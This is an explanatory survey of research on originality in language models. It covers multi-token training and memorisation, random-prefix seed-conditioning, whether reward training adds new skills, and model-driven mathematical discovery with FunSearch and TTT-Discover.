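Ordinary fine-tuning teaches a model to predict each token from the correct tokens before it. Nagarajan and colleagues argue that this gives the model a shortcut in the sibling task. When it learns to predict the parent, the two siblings are already in its input, so it only has to look up which parent they share. Once it can do that, predicting the parent no longer trains it to plan.

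The second sibling then becomes the hard part. Without first choosing a parent, the model has to learn which children can follow which other children, about 1.25 million ordered pairs. A model that chose the parent first would need to learn only the 2,500 links between parents and children. An earlier paper, *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024), called the same kind of shortcut a Clever Hans cheat, after the horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading cues from its questioner. Next-token training failed outright on that paper's planning task, but it does work on the four newer tasks, though it should need far more data.

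Multi-token training takes the shortcut away. In the version that the researchers used, called teacherless training, the training program replaces the answer tokens in the input with a meaningless dummy token, written here as $, and the model predicts the whole answer at once:

L = −Σₜ log P(yₜ | x, $ … $)

The siblings are no longer in the input when the model predicts the parent, so it can't look the parent up. The researchers combined this loss with the ordinary one, giving it half the weight in the discovery tasks and three-quarters in the construction tasks. The trained model still generated answers one token at a time.

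The researchers fine-tuned Gemma v1, an early Google model with 2 billion weights, using next-token and multi-token training, and calculated each score from 1,024 outputs. Multi-token training raised the score on all four tasks, nearly fivefold on the two discovery tasks. It also greatly reduced memorisation, the share of outputs that were copies of training examples. Copying was the main reason for low scores in almost every setting, ahead of incoherence and repetition. The comparison somewhat favoured next-token training, because the researchers had chosen learning rates that suited it. The advantage of multi-token training mostly persisted when they varied the learning rate, batch size and task difficulty, with occasional exceptions in line construction.

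This is good evidence for the sceptics' claim that models repeat their training examples when a task calls for new combinations. But the same model copied much less after learning from the same examples with a different loss, so heavy copying isn't inevitable with fine-tuning. The difference between the two losses should also shrink as the training set grows, because the model will eventually see enough pairs to learn them even with the original loss. That makes the result more relevant to fine-tuning, where data is often scarce, than to pretraining.

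The benefit of teacherless training also depends on the size of the model. GPT-2, with 86 million weights, gained little or nothing from it, probably because the objective is hard for small models to learn. A diffusion model of about the same size, which starts with a fully masked sequence and fills in the tokens in any order over 128 steps, scored up to five times as high as GPT-2 with next-token training. On the construction tasks, though, it copied slightly more than GPT-2 did.

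The GPT-2 experiments also show that outputs can become more varied while becoming less original. During next-token training on the sibling task, the number of different valid outputs kept rising, but the score peaked after about 10,000 steps and then fell because more and more of them were copies. With teacherless training, the score was still rising at 20,000 steps, when it overtook the next-token score. Someone who measured only variety would have chosen the model that copied more.

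### The order of the tokens

If the shortcut explains the low scores, putting the parent first should help next-token training, because the model could choose a parent, then one of its children, then another, without ever planning ahead. When Nagarajan and colleagues tried this, the next-token score rose but stayed well below the multi-token score for the original order, so the shortcut is probably not the whole explanation. Multi-token training with the parent first scored highest.

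Training on text in a different order, which some researchers have proposed as a fix for next-token prediction, can't help with the other three tasks. Each link in a triangle or a ring depends on the others in the same way, so no link is a natural starting point. A crossword has the same problem, because every word has to fit the words that cross it, whereas one can write a pun by starting with the punchline and working backwards.

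Current models can write out a plan before answering, which might let them choose their own order, but the study didn't test this. The researchers doubt that planning this way would be an efficient way to find varied answers, because a model might have to list a huge number of candidates and check them one by one. This worry is reasonable for very large search spaces, but it gives little indication of how well current reasoning models would do on graphs of this size.

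### Random prefixes

Besides sampling at different temperatures, Nagarajan and colleagues tried adding randomness to the input, a method they call seed-conditioning. They put an unrelated random string, usually ten capital letters, in front of each training example. At test time, they gave the model new random strings to continue.

With a new prefix each time, the models produced varied and original answers even when they always picked the most probable token, a method that gives the same answer every time without a prefix. When trained without prefixes, Gemma scored close to zero even with temperature sampling, because it kept returning the same few answers. The comparison between next-token and multi-token training used prefixes in both conditions, so the nearly fivefold difference is in addition to any effect of the prefixes. Longer prefixes worked better than shorter ones.

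In a breakdown of the GPT-2 results, multi-token training reduced copying, while prefixes made the outputs more varied but hardly reduced copying. The prefixes also helped rule out the possibility that multi-token training reduces copying by preventing the model from storing its examples. The multi-token model reproduced a training example perfectly when given the matching prefix, but produced mostly new answers when given unfamiliar prefixes. A model can evidently store its training examples exactly and still produce original ones, much as GPT-4o mixed a memorised speech from *Americanah* with dialogue of its own.

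Nobody has fully explained why meaningless strings help. One suggestion is that a prefix fixes a single idea at the start, so the model doesn't have to compute each token's probability across many possible ideas. For GPT-2 on the discovery tasks, there is a simpler explanation. The software limited it to the 50 most probable tokens, which excluded most of the valid children or points, and different prefixes brought different tokens into the top 50. Without that limit, prefixes gave GPT-2 no advantage over temperature on those two tasks. They gave the diffusion model no advantage either.

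Training with prefixes requires fine-tuning the whole model, which is much less convenient than changing the temperature. Later work suggests that random input can have some effect without such training. In *Moir* (2026), more than 52 per cent of the texts that OLMo-2-7B-Instruct generated from an empty prompt began with the same chat formatting marker. After researchers placed one random token at the start, no opening token appeared in more than 0.66 per cent of the texts. The openings became more varied, but this is weak evidence that the content became more original. *Gacha Decoding* (2026) includes a version for chat models, in which the prompt contains a random string and an instruction to base any arbitrary choices on it.

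Corrupting the prompt is another way to add randomness to the input. In *Noise Your Prompt* (2026), small diffusion-type language models trained on partly corrupted prompts found a wider range of solutions to combinatorial puzzles than models trained only on clean prompts. With ordinary language, the method brought some improvement on summaries but none on open-ended dialogue.

### What the count leaves out

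Every original output in these tasks is of the same kind as the training examples. A new pair of siblings is new in the way that an unseen grammatical string is new, and a model gets no more credit for a surprising pair than for a dull one. Nagarajan and colleagues acknowledge this, and say that the tasks capture only some of the computational skills that creativity requires. The tasks leave out transformational creativity, because an output that broke the rules would count as incoherent. They also leave out value, beyond requiring that an output be valid.

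They also argue that failure on such simple tasks guarantees failure on more complex ones, which seems too strong. A model writing a pun can draw on a huge amount of pretraining about words, while a model learning an invented family tree has only the examples it is given. The failure shows how a training method performs when data is scarce, and more familiar material could partly compensate.

In *Combinatorial Creativity*, Schapiro, Gladstone and colleagues (2025) object that the score treats novelty as yes-or-no, fixes the form of the output and barely measures usefulness. In their task, a model learns labelled links between concepts and must then connect two concepts by a path of any length. Longer paths and rarer labels count as more novel. The prompt can also require some labels and forbid others. Meeting these requirements stands in for usefulness, much as a research plan must include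 a proper baseline and avoid unaffordable experiments. Their score multiplies novelty by usefulness, so a path that breaks a requirement scores zero.

Schapiro and colleagues trained models with about 1 million, 10 million and 100 million weights. Larger models scored higher, but at every size the paths became less novel as the number of requirements grew. They think this trade-off may explain why models' research ideas look novel as proposals but disappoint when someone carries them out. That link is speculative. Each added requirement leaves fewer paths to choose from, so some of the decline may come from the task itself. The largest model also had only about a ten-thousandth as many weights as today's leading models.

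The same kind of count works for more practical outputs if a program can check them. *How Creative Are Large Language Models in Generating Molecules?* (2026) reports the share of generated molecules that meet all the requirements of a task, are absent from a reference dataset and don't repeat one another. This adds a test of usefulness, but a molecule missing from the reference dataset could still have been in the model's pretraining data. *CreativeBench* (2026) scores computer programs by multiplying their correctness by their distance from known solutions. Its rankings agreed fairly well with those of experts (rank correlation 0.78).

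### Later tests and larger models

In *Multiple Token Divergence*, Herrmann, Alcaide and colleagues (2025) reused all four original tasks to test a different way of choosing tokens. They added a small module to each model that guesses the next token without most of the network's computation. They could then shift the model's probabilities towards or away from that guess. In the discovery tasks, shifting towards the guess raised the score, apparently because it led the model away from memorised answers. In the construction tasks, shifting away from it worked better, and seems to have made more of the outputs valid. On every task, the best combination of shift and temperature scored higher than the best temperature alone. Some of the copying can therefore be avoided when the model generates its answers.

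The researchers also tried the method on short stories by MiMo, a model with 7 billion weights. A judge model rated the stories highest for overall impression and nine other qualities when the researchers shifted the probabilities slightly away from the low-compute guess. The unaltered model did best on six qualities, including coherence. This hints that the method also works on real prose, though no human readers took part.

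There is little evidence that multi-token training itself helps with ordinary language. Nagarajan and colleagues fine-tuned several sizes of GPT-2 to summarise news articles. On one dataset, multi-token training made the larger models' summaries slightly more varied at the same quality, but on the other the effect appeared only at some model sizes. Random prefixes made no difference to variety. This was a weak test because, as the researchers point out, summaries leave little room for originality.

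At larger scales, researchers have mostly tested whether multi-token training makes models more accurate. *Better & Faster Large Language Models via Multi-token Prediction* (2024) tested models with 7 billion weights that predict the next two or four tokens at each step. Predicting two tokens brought no improvement on standard multiple-choice tests and predicting four made the results slightly worse, but the models wrote slightly better summaries. Looking a few tokens ahead may not be far enough. *Predicting the Order of Upcoming Tokens Improves Language Modeling* (2025) reports that multi-token models failed to find the right route through a graph with five branches of length five, while a model trained to predict the order of upcoming tokens solved it perfectly. In *Beyond Multi-Token Prediction*, Mahajan and colleagues trained models with 3 and 8 billion weights to predict a compact summary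 of the text to come, and these beat both next-token and multi-token models in mathematics, reasoning and coding.

Large models may also learn to look ahead without any special training. *Your LLM Knows the Future* (2025) found that ordinary next-token models already contain a lot of information about later tokens, and that light fine-tuning lets them use it to predict several tokens at once. If that information includes something like a plan, a large pretrained model might depend less on the shortcut than Gemma did, and the fivefold gap could be much smaller for current models.

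## Whether further training adds new skills

Some researchers think reinforcement fine-tuning only brings out abilities a model already has, even when it turns a model that usually fails at competition mathematics into one that usually succeeds. If they are right, the trained model's solutions may be new to its users, but the pretrained model would also have produced them given enough attempts.

### The reweighting argument

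The argument rests on the formula for reward training with a drift penalty, in which an answer's new probability is proportional to its old probability times exp(r/β). Suppose a checker gives a reward *r* of 1 to the correct answer and 0 to everything else, and the penalty strength β is 0.1. Training then multiplies the weight of the correct answer by e¹⁰, or about 22,026, and leaves the other weights alone. If the base model gives the correct answer once in 1,000 attempts, its new probability is

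(0.001 × 22,026) / (0.001 × 22,026 + 0.999) ≈ 0.96

If a model gives an answer zero probability, training it with rewards leaves that probability at zero, however large the reward. Lv, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Link Between RLHF and Contrastive Learning*, conclude that such training amplifies abilities but can't create them. They count a model as able to answer a question if it gives the correct answer any probability above zero.

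That definition is too broad to be useful. A language model computes a score for each token and converts the scores into probabilities with an exponential function, which never returns exactly zero. By this standard, even a model with random weights would count as able to prove Fermat's last theorem. In practice, it matters how rare the answer is. With the same reward and penalty, the probability of a one-in-a-million answer would rise to only 2 per cent. This limit depends on the penalty, since halving β raises the multiplier to about 485 million. *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (Mittal, Gagnon and Lajoie, 2026) points out that many developers drop the penalty altogether.

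Sampling is a harder limit to overcome. Reward training can only reinforce answers that the model produces, and it often draws just 8 to 32 per problem. A one-in-1,000 answer has about a 3 per cent chance of appearing among 32 attempts, and a one-in-a-billion answer will practically never appear. If every attempt fails, none scores above the group's average, so the model learns nothing from that problem. The dispute is therefore about what a model can find in a feasible number of samples.

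The formula also treats each problem separately, although the model uses the same weights for all of them. Success on easier problems could make the right answer to a harder one more likely, even if the model never produced that answer during training. Experiments are needed to show how often this happens.

### Giving the base model more attempts

The usual test compares the two models' pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts at a problem is correct. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, then

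pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

A base model might solve problem A in 10 per cent of attempts and problem B in 2 per cent. If training changes these rates to 90 per cent and zero, the average pass@1 rises from 6 to 45 per cent, so the trained model looks far better. But with 256 attempts the base model will almost certainly solve both problems, while the trained model can solve only A.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On one set of mathematics problems, a base model with 32 billion weights solved about 9 per cent more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts. In another experiment, the success rate on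 the training problems with one attempt rose from 26.1 to 42.5 per cent during training, while the share solved within 256 attempts fell.

Lucky guesses could inflate the base models' scores in mathematics, because the checker grades only the final answer. The researchers read the reasoning for the 25 hardest school-level problems that a base model had solved. For 24 of them, at least one attempt had reached the answer by valid reasoning. Results were similar in programming, where guessing is unlikely to succeed because a solution has to pass a whole set of tests.

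This is good evidence that reward training mostly made those models more reliable. However, the models were fairly small ones from 2025, and Yue and colleagues leave open whether much more training would eventually put the trained models ahead. A high pass@k also isn't the same as a usable skill, because someone with 1,000 solutions, one of them correct, still has to find the correct one.

Reward training also does more than make a model's most probable answers more probable. Mittal and colleagues compared it with "sharpening", which does only that, without checking whether the answers are correct. Sharpening sometimes came close to reward training on easier mathematics problems, but reward training was consistently better on harder competition problems. Even if the reward only selects among the model's own answers, it supplies information about which ones are right.

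### Models that stay ahead

Supervised fine-tuning can overcome the sampling limit because the training answers come from outside the model. In the same study, Yue and colleagues tested a model with 7 billion weights that had been trained on long solutions written by a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1. The fine-tuned model scored well above its base model at every *k* they tested.

A newer method makes such outside answers easier to learn from. Karan, Chen and Du (2026), in *Finetuning with Sampling*, cut off an expert's answer at a random point and have the base model finish it in its own words while shown the expert's full solution. They repeat this many times, using an acceptance rule that favours text to which the base model assigns high probability. Fine-tuning on the resulting answers raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on chemistry problems from 34 to 66 per cent, compared with 62 per cent for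 the unaltered answers, and the model lost less of its earlier ability. Olmo 3 7B, fine-tuned with the same method, kept a clear lead in pass@k up to very large *k*. On one problem that the original model had never solved, the fine-tuned model succeeded in 67.2 per cent of attempts.

These skills were new to the smaller models, but GPT-5 already had them, since it had written the chemistry solutions. Reward training without a teacher is a stricter test of whether training adds new skills. In *RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies*, the researchers pretrained a model on chains of simple rules for rewriting symbols, so they knew exactly what its training data contained. After further training that rewarded only correct final answers, the model solved new problems that the pretrained version rarely solved even with far more attempts.

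*KARL* (2026) reports similar gains for a large model that searches document collections. After three rounds of reward training on writing biomedical reports, the better of the model's two attempts scored higher on average than the best of the original model's sixteen. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained the model to find answers scattered across web documents. They left questions that the original model had failed in all sixteen attempts out of the training, yet the trained model solved 37.2 per cent of these at least some of the time. Practice on some questions apparently helped with others, as one would expect when the model uses the same weights for all of them.

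But sixteen attempts are too few to establish that a model can't answer a question. In Yue and colleagues' tests, the base models often needed tens or hundreds of attempts to catch up. A model with a 5 per cent chance of answering a question correctly on each attempt will fail sixteen times in a row 44 per cent of the time, so some of the 37.2 per cent could be luck. The rewriting experiment is better evidence of a new skill because it used many more attempts and a known pretraining set, but its task is artificial.

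### Combining skills the model already has

A model could also gain a new skill by combining old ones. For example, operation *F* moves the first digit of a string to the end, and operation *G* adds 3 to the first digit (going back to 0 after 9). Applying *F* to 40718 gives 07184, and applying *G* to that gives 37184. A model may do each operation perfectly and still fail to do one after the other.

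Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, used a string task of this kind. They first taught a model the separate functions without showing it any combinations. They then used reward training to teach it to combine them, and the ability carried over to new settings. They regard this as a new skill and compare it to how people build new skills from old ones.

Cheng, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite*, tested a combination of skills closer to everyday work, using invented biographies and a model with 1.5 billion weights. For example, to say what the business partner of a magazine's new editor did for a living, the model had to read in the prompt who the editor was, then recall from training who her partner was and what he did. After supervised fine-tuning on such combined questions, the model scored 90 per cent on familiar chains of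 relations but only 18 per cent on chains that included a relation absent from the training questions. After fine-tuning on the two skills separately, it scored 35 and 24 per cent respectively.

Reward training on the combined questions then produced large gains only in the model that had first learned both separate skills. The model that had already practised combined questions gained almost nothing. Cheng and colleagues conclude that supervised fine-tuning relies on rote memorisation. This seems too strong, because their supervised model scored 76 per cent on new chains of familiar relations, which it could not have memorised.

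*OMEGA* (2025) reports less encouraging results. It divides mathematical generalisation into exploratory, compositional and transformative kinds, much like Boden's three kinds of creativity. Reward training brought models to more than 69 per cent accuracy on many single skills, but in most cases they still failed when a problem required two skills together. Accuracy stayed near zero in most settings when a problem required a new strategy. The models tested are far weaker than today's leading ones, so the study is better evidence about the training method than about what AI can do now.

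*Select and Improve* (2026) found that reward training extended a model's ability from two-part calculations to chains of three to five parts. Without some two-part examples in the earlier supervised training, reward training achieved nothing, even though the model knew every separate step. The researchers acknowledge that this is in tension with Yuan and colleagues' result. Part of the gain may come from coping with longer problems rather than from combining skills. Park, Kaur and Arora say in *How does RL induce skill composition?* that researchers often confuse the two.

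### Combinations in prose

Earlier work tested whether models could combine skills in ordinary writing. *Skill-Mix* (Yu, Kaur and colleagues, 2023) listed 101 skills, such as metaphor, red herring and simple logical arguments, and 100 fairly uncommon topics. A program picks *k* skills and a topic at random, and the model has to use all the skills in a few sentences on that topic. In one example, the topic was duelling and the skills were metaphor, self-serving bias, a statistical argument and everyday physics. GPT-4 wrote in the voice of a duellist whose victory was "as certain as an object's fall to the ground" and who could lose only because of uneven ground.

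The researchers used a counting argument to show that some of GPT-4's successes must have involved new combinations. They first removed the 17 most common skills. In a large public collection of training text, each remaining skill appeared in at most 1.44 per cent of sentences on average and each topic in at most 0.22 per cent, and there were at most 50 billion sentences. If skills and topics occur independently, the expected number of sentences containing a particular set of five skills and a topic is at most

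0.0144⁵ × 0.0022 × 50,000,000,000 ≈ 0.07

At most 7 per cent of the possible combinations can occur in the collection, but GPT-4 earned full marks on about 12 per cent of the combinations it tried. Even if it succeeded on every combination in the collection, over 40 per cent of its successes would be on combinations that never appeared there. With six skills, the expected number of appearances per combination falls to about 0.001, but GPT-4 still earned full marks on 8 per cent.

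The assumption of independence is doubtful. A line from a political speech might contain several rhetorical devices at once, and such clustering makes some combinations much more common than the formula predicts. Yu and colleagues checked independence only for pairs of skills. GPT-4 may also have trained on more text than the collection contains. These problems could invalidate the result for five skills, but the result for six has a margin of about eighty-fold. The argument counts fairly strongly against the idea that GPT-4 could only repeat combinations it had seen. It doesn't show that GPT-4 wrote well, and the prompt told the model which skills to combine.

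Zhao, Kaur and colleagues (2024), in *Can Models Learn Skill Composition from Examples?*, then asked whether fine-tuning could teach this ability to smaller models, all now long out of date. They had GPT-4 write about 14,000 short texts with one, two or three skills each. The texts that combined skills used only literary and rhetorical skills. They then tested the models on combinations of other skills, such as logic and common-sense reasoning, that the models had practised only one at a time. The table shows how often a model earned full marks in at least one of three attempts.

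| Model and fine-tuning texts | Three skills | Four skills | Five skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B, no fine-tuning | 4% | 1% | 0% |
| Llama 2 13B, single skills only | 5% | 1% | 0% |
| Llama 2 13B, one to three skills | 37% | 9% | 2% |
| Mistral 7B, no fine-tuning | 8% | 1% | 1% |
| Mistral 7B, single skills only | 20% | 5% | 4% |
| Mistral 7B, one to three skills | 49% | 26% | 13% |

No fine-tuning text combined these skills, and none combined more than three skills of any kind, so the models had learned something general about combining skills. Fine-tuning on single skills helped much less. GPT-4 both wrote the training texts and graded the results, but grading by Claude 3 Opus showed the same trend for Llama. The result also contradicts the view that supervised fine-tuning teaches only the combinations in its training texts.

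*Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) reports a related asymmetry in reward training, where practice on combined tasks improved the separate skills more than practice on separate skills improved performance on combined tasks.

### Three regimes

Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, proposes that these studies disagree because their models started from different states. Two measurements describe this state: how often the model produces a complete correct solution within a realistic number of attempts, and how reliably it carries out each step when told which step to do.

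In the amplification regime, the model knows the steps and already finds some complete solutions. Reward training makes those solutions frequent, so pass@1 should rise a lot and pass@k at large *k* should rise very little, as Yue and colleagues found. In the composition-limited regime, the model knows the steps but hardly ever combines them. Reward training may teach it to combine them if it occasionally succeeds. Otherwise, it needs worked examples or other help. In the acquisition-limited regime, the model lacks at least one step and probably has to learn it from other data first.

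Qu tested the proposal on three small models, using the operations *F* and *G* in sequences of two to four steps. Each model went through several versions of supervised training, followed by the same reward training. The table gives pass@1 on 150 new problems before and after the reward training.

| Supervised training | Qwen3-1.7B | Gemma-3-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| *F* only | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
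| *F*, then 100 mixed sequences | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| *F*, then 300 mixed sequences | 0.3% → 17% | 0.1% → 23% | 0.5% → 40% |
| *F* and *G* separately | 0% → 0% | 0% → 48% | 0% → 0% |
| *F* and *G*, then 100 mixed sequences | 6% → 45% | 55% → 98% | 5% → 31% |
| *F* and *G*, then 300 mixed sequences | 75% → 99% | 96% → 99% | 19% → 87% |

Knowing both operations was not enough for the two Qwen models, but reward training worked after they were given 100 examples of combining them. Gemma learned to combine them without such examples. Before reward training, it had solved 6 of the 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts, and these rare successes were apparently enough for the training to work. Something similar could explain why Yuan and colleagues' model learned to combine functions when the one in *Select and Improve* did not, though neither result confirms this.

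Training did more than make already frequent answers more frequent. With *F*, *G* and 100 mixed sequences, Qwen3's pass@64 rose from 18 to 48 per cent. A model that starts with a few successes can therefore learn to solve problems that it previously failed in all 64 attempts.

The experiments support the first measurement much better than the second. Models that had seen *G* only inside 300 mixed sequences almost always failed when asked to perform *G* alone, yet reward training still improved them. They had evidently learned to use *G* in context, which the test of separate steps did not detect. Qu acknowledges that no one has yet shown that the second measurement improves predictions. This leaves a simpler rule, that reward training needs some successes to work with. The rule is plausible well beyond strings of digits, but Qu's experiments don't test it there.

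### Creative work without a checker

The same rule should apply to fiction, but success is harder to define. No program can check whether a story is good, so the reward has to come from people or a judge model. A story is also hard to divide into separate steps like *F* and *G*.

A judge with conventional taste would also limit how much reward training can increase originality. Suppose the base model writes a conventional story 100 times as often as an original one, and the judge gives both a reward of 1. Training multiplies both probabilities by the same factor, so the conventional story remains 100 times as likely. With β at 0.1, the original story would need a reward 0.46 higher (0.1 × ln 100) to become equally likely. Judges who slightly prefer familiar writing would widen the gap, which fits the loss of variety in post-trained models' fiction.

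On the other hand, making a rare success common is worth more in fiction than in mathematics. A program can search thousands of attempted proofs for a correct one, and developers can train a model on a single open problem, but few people would read a thousand stories to find a good one. A model that wrote a good story half the time would help a writer a lot, even if the base model could already write one occasionally.

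Supervised fine-tuning needs no judge because the chosen texts serve as the standard. The models trained on single novelists suggest that it can make a model often write in a style the base model would hardly ever produce. Zhao and colleagues' results give some reason to expect that training on examples that combine several techniques will help a model combine others. But their prompts named the skills and the topic, so the study did not test whether the models could choose a combination worth writing.

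## New results on open mathematical problems

Open mathematical problems test originality in a way that stories don't, because a model that produces a better construction than any mathematician has published can't simply have retrieved it from its training data. For some problems, a program can also check the construction in seconds, without relying on a judge's taste. Both prompting and fine-tuning have produced new results on such problems. The clearest comparison is between FunSearch, which puts a model's best earlier attempts back into its prompt, and TTT-Discover, which also trains the model on its attempts.

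### FunSearch and cap sets

*Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2023) introduced FunSearch and applied it to the cap set problem. The problem is to find the largest cap set, which is a set of points with no three on a line, in a grid where every coordinate is 0, 1 or 2. Three different points lie on a line if their values in each coordinate add up to a multiple of 3, so a line can leave the grid on one side and come back on the other.

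In two dimensions, the grid has nine points, and (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1) form a cap set. Adding any fifth point creates a line. For example, (2,2) lies on a line with (0,0) and (1,1), because their first coordinates add up to 3 and so do their second coordinates. In eight dimensions, the grid has 6,561 points and too many possible sets to try them all. Mathematicians know the exact maximum size of a cap set only up to six dimensions, and the largest they had found in eight dimensions had 496 points.

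In FunSearch, the model doesn't write a list of points. It writes a short program, the priority function, that gives each point a number. A second program, which the researchers wrote, goes through the points from the highest number to the lowest and adds each one to the set unless it would complete a line. The size of the finished set is the score. The search began with a function that gave every point the same priority, and each round had four steps:

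1. FunSearch picks two earlier priority functions, favouring high scores and short programs.
2. It puts them in a prompt, with the lower-scoring one labelled version 0 and the higher-scoring one version 1, followed by an empty heading for version 2.
3. The model writes version 2.
4. An evaluator runs the new function and scores it. Functions that crash or give invalid results are thrown away, and the rest become available for later prompts.

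This is few-shot prompting with two examples, where the second improves on the first and the model is meant to continue the improvement. Two functions worked better than one, and adding more made little further difference. Models tend to copy the examples in their prompts, but copying does little harm here because a copy scores no higher than the original.

The greater risk is that the whole search settles on one mediocre idea, so FunSearch keeps several separate populations of programs, called islands. Every four hours it empties the worse half of the islands and restarts each with the best program from one of the surviving islands. Within an island, it groups programs that get the same scores, so that many variants of one idea don't crowd out everything else.

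FunSearch found a cap set of 512 points in eight dimensions after about a million samples, but only 4 of 140 runs succeeded. At that rate, about 100 runs would give a 95 per cent chance of at least one success.

The earlier record came from a complicated method of combining smaller cap sets, and the model had not been given that method. The function that beat the record raised or lowered a point's priority partly according to whether certain coordinates matched, such as the second and the last. Romera-Paredes and colleagues simplified the function and worked out an explicit construction of the set, which consists of four groups of 128 points. They also noticed that the new set strikingly resembles the Hill cap, a well-known cap set of 112 points in six dimensions, so its structure was partly familiar.

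### What people contributed to FunSearch

The researchers chose the problem and wrote both the evaluator and the procedure that turns priorities into a cap set, so the model had to invent only the hardest part. They contributed more on a related problem, which is how fast cap sets grow as the number of dimensions increases. Mathematicians measure this growth by taking the *n*th root of the size of a cap set in *n* dimensions. For 512 points in eight dimensions, this gives about 2.18. Other constructions had already shown that the long-run growth rate is at least 2.2180, and FunSearch raised this lower bound to 2.2184.

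The researchers then read the winning program and saw that it treated the twelve coordinates as four groups of three. The set it built stayed the same when they rotated the coordinates within any group. They restricted the search to sets with this kind of symmetry, which made larger cases manageable, and FunSearch reached 2.2202. About four-fifths of the total improvement came after people noticed this symmetry in the model's code. Fawzi and Romera Paredes (2023), in *FunSearch*, present this as an example of people and the system working together. The best known upper limit is 2.756, so a large gap remains.

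Romera-Paredes and colleagues think the model probably uses little context about the problem and is better seen as a source of varied programs that occasionally contain an interesting idea. Each idea improves only slightly on the last, and the evaluator keeps the improvements. This view fits the very large number of samples and the small share of successful runs.

FunSearch also worked on bin packing, where items of different sizes arrive one at a time and have to go into as few bins as possible. A common rule is to put each item in the fullest bin that can take it. Several of FunSearch's programs followed an idea that is still easy to recognise. They used the fullest bin only when the item fitted very tightly, and otherwise left more room, which avoids small gaps that nothing will ever fill. On simulated lists of 100,000 items, a FunSearch program used 0.03 per cent more bins than the theoretical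 minimum, while the common rule used 3.79 per cent more.

FunSearch relied on fine-tuning as well as prompting. Google had fine-tuned FunSearch's model, Codey, on a large collection of code, though Codey wasn't trained on cap sets. This specialised training soon became less important. In a December 2024 update, Fawzi and Romera Paredes write that a general model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, was good enough for a later version that worked on programming contests.

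### Training on one problem

Google DeepMind's next system of this kind, AlphaEvolve, also kept its models frozen. Besides earlier solutions, its prompts could include notes and intermediate results from earlier attempts. One of its targets was the minimum overlap problem, which Paul Erdős posed in 1955. The aim is to split the numbers from 1 to 2*n* into two equal groups, A and B, so that when you subtract every number in B from every number in A, the most common difference occurs as few times as possible.

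With the numbers 1 to 4, the groups {1, 2} and {3, 4} give the differences −2, −3, −1 and −2. The difference −2 occurs twice, so the highest count is 2. The groups {1, 4} and {2, 3} give −1, −2, 2 and 1, so the highest count is 1. For very large *n*, the smallest possible highest count divided by *n* approaches a constant whose exact value is unknown. Mathematicians had shown that it lies between 0.379005 and 0.380927. The upper limit can be lowered by finding a suitable step function, a curve made of flat pieces that describes how densely one of the groups fills each part of the range. AlphaEvolve found one with 95 pieces that lowered the limit to 0.380924.

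In January 2026, Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues lowered it to 0.380876 with a method called TTT-Discover, described in *Learning to Discover at Test Time*. The loop resembles FunSearch's. The model receives the problem and an earlier solution, then writes a program that searches for a better one. The program can run for up to ten minutes, and its result gets a score. Unlike FunSearch, TTT-Discover then uses the scores for reinforcement fine-tuning, so the model's weights change while it works on the problem. The trained model only has to find one excellent solution to this problem, so it doesn't matter if it becomes worse at everything else.

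That purpose calls for a different training objective. Ordinary reward training raises the average score, which can favour safe answers. TTT-Discover instead maximises

J = log E[exp(βR)]

where *R* is the score of an attempt, E is the average over attempts and β is a positive number. The exponential makes high scores count for far more than middling ones. Suppose one version of a model always scores 0.8, while another scores 0.6 nine times out of ten and 1.0 the tenth time. The first version has the better average, 0.8 against 0.64. But if β is 20, *J* is 16 for the first version and about 17.7 for the second, so training favours the version that occasionally does something outstanding.

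As β grows, the objective approaches the single best score. A very large β makes early training unstable, while a small β gives too weak a signal later, when improvements become tiny. TTT-Discover therefore adjusts β for each starting solution so that no step changes the model's probabilities too much.

The method also has to decide which earlier solution to start from. It gives each stored solution *s* the value

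Q(s) + c · P(s) · √(1 + T) / (1 + n(s))

and usually continues from those with the highest values. *Q* is the best score that any attempt starting from *s* has reached, or the score of *s* itself if nobody has tried it yet. *P* is higher for solutions that rank well, *n* counts the attempts that started from *s* or its descendants, *T* is the total number of such attempts, and *c* sets how strongly the rule favours exploration. If two solutions have the same *P*, one that has never served as a starting point gets a bonus 25 times as large as one that has served 24 times. Using the best result in *Q* instead of the average means that a starting point with many failures and one success stays attractive.

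Yuksekgonul and colleagues trained gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, with LoRA at rank 32. Each run had 50 steps of 512 attempts, or 25,600 in all, and cost about $500. They also took 25,600 independent attempts from the same model without this training. The table compares the results on seven problems. Lower is better for the two upper limits and the running time, and higher is better for the rest.

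| Problem | Best human result | Best earlier AI result | Untrained model | TTT-Discover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erdős' minimum overlap (upper limit) | 0.380927 | 0.380924 | 0.380906 | 0.380876 |
| First autocorrelation inequality (upper limit) | 1.50973 | 1.50314 | 1.51004 | 1.50287 |
| Second autocorrelation inequality (lower limit) | 0.9015 | 0.9610 | 0.9344 | 0.9591 |
| Program for a graphics processor (microseconds) | 1,371 | – | 5,390 | 1,161 |
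| Contest in geometry (points) | 566,997 | 558,026 | 554,171 | 567,062 |
| Contest in scheduling (points) | 847,674,723 | 848,373,282 | 772,429,752 | 848,414,228 |
| Removing noise from cell data (score) | 0.64 | – | 0.62 | 0.71 |

The first autocorrelation inequality concerns the sum of two random numbers drawn independently from the same distribution on an interval of width one-half. The question is how low the highest peak in the distribution of the sum can be. If every number in the interval is equally likely, the peak is 2. TTT-Discover found a distribution with 30,000 flat pieces that lowers it to about 1.503.

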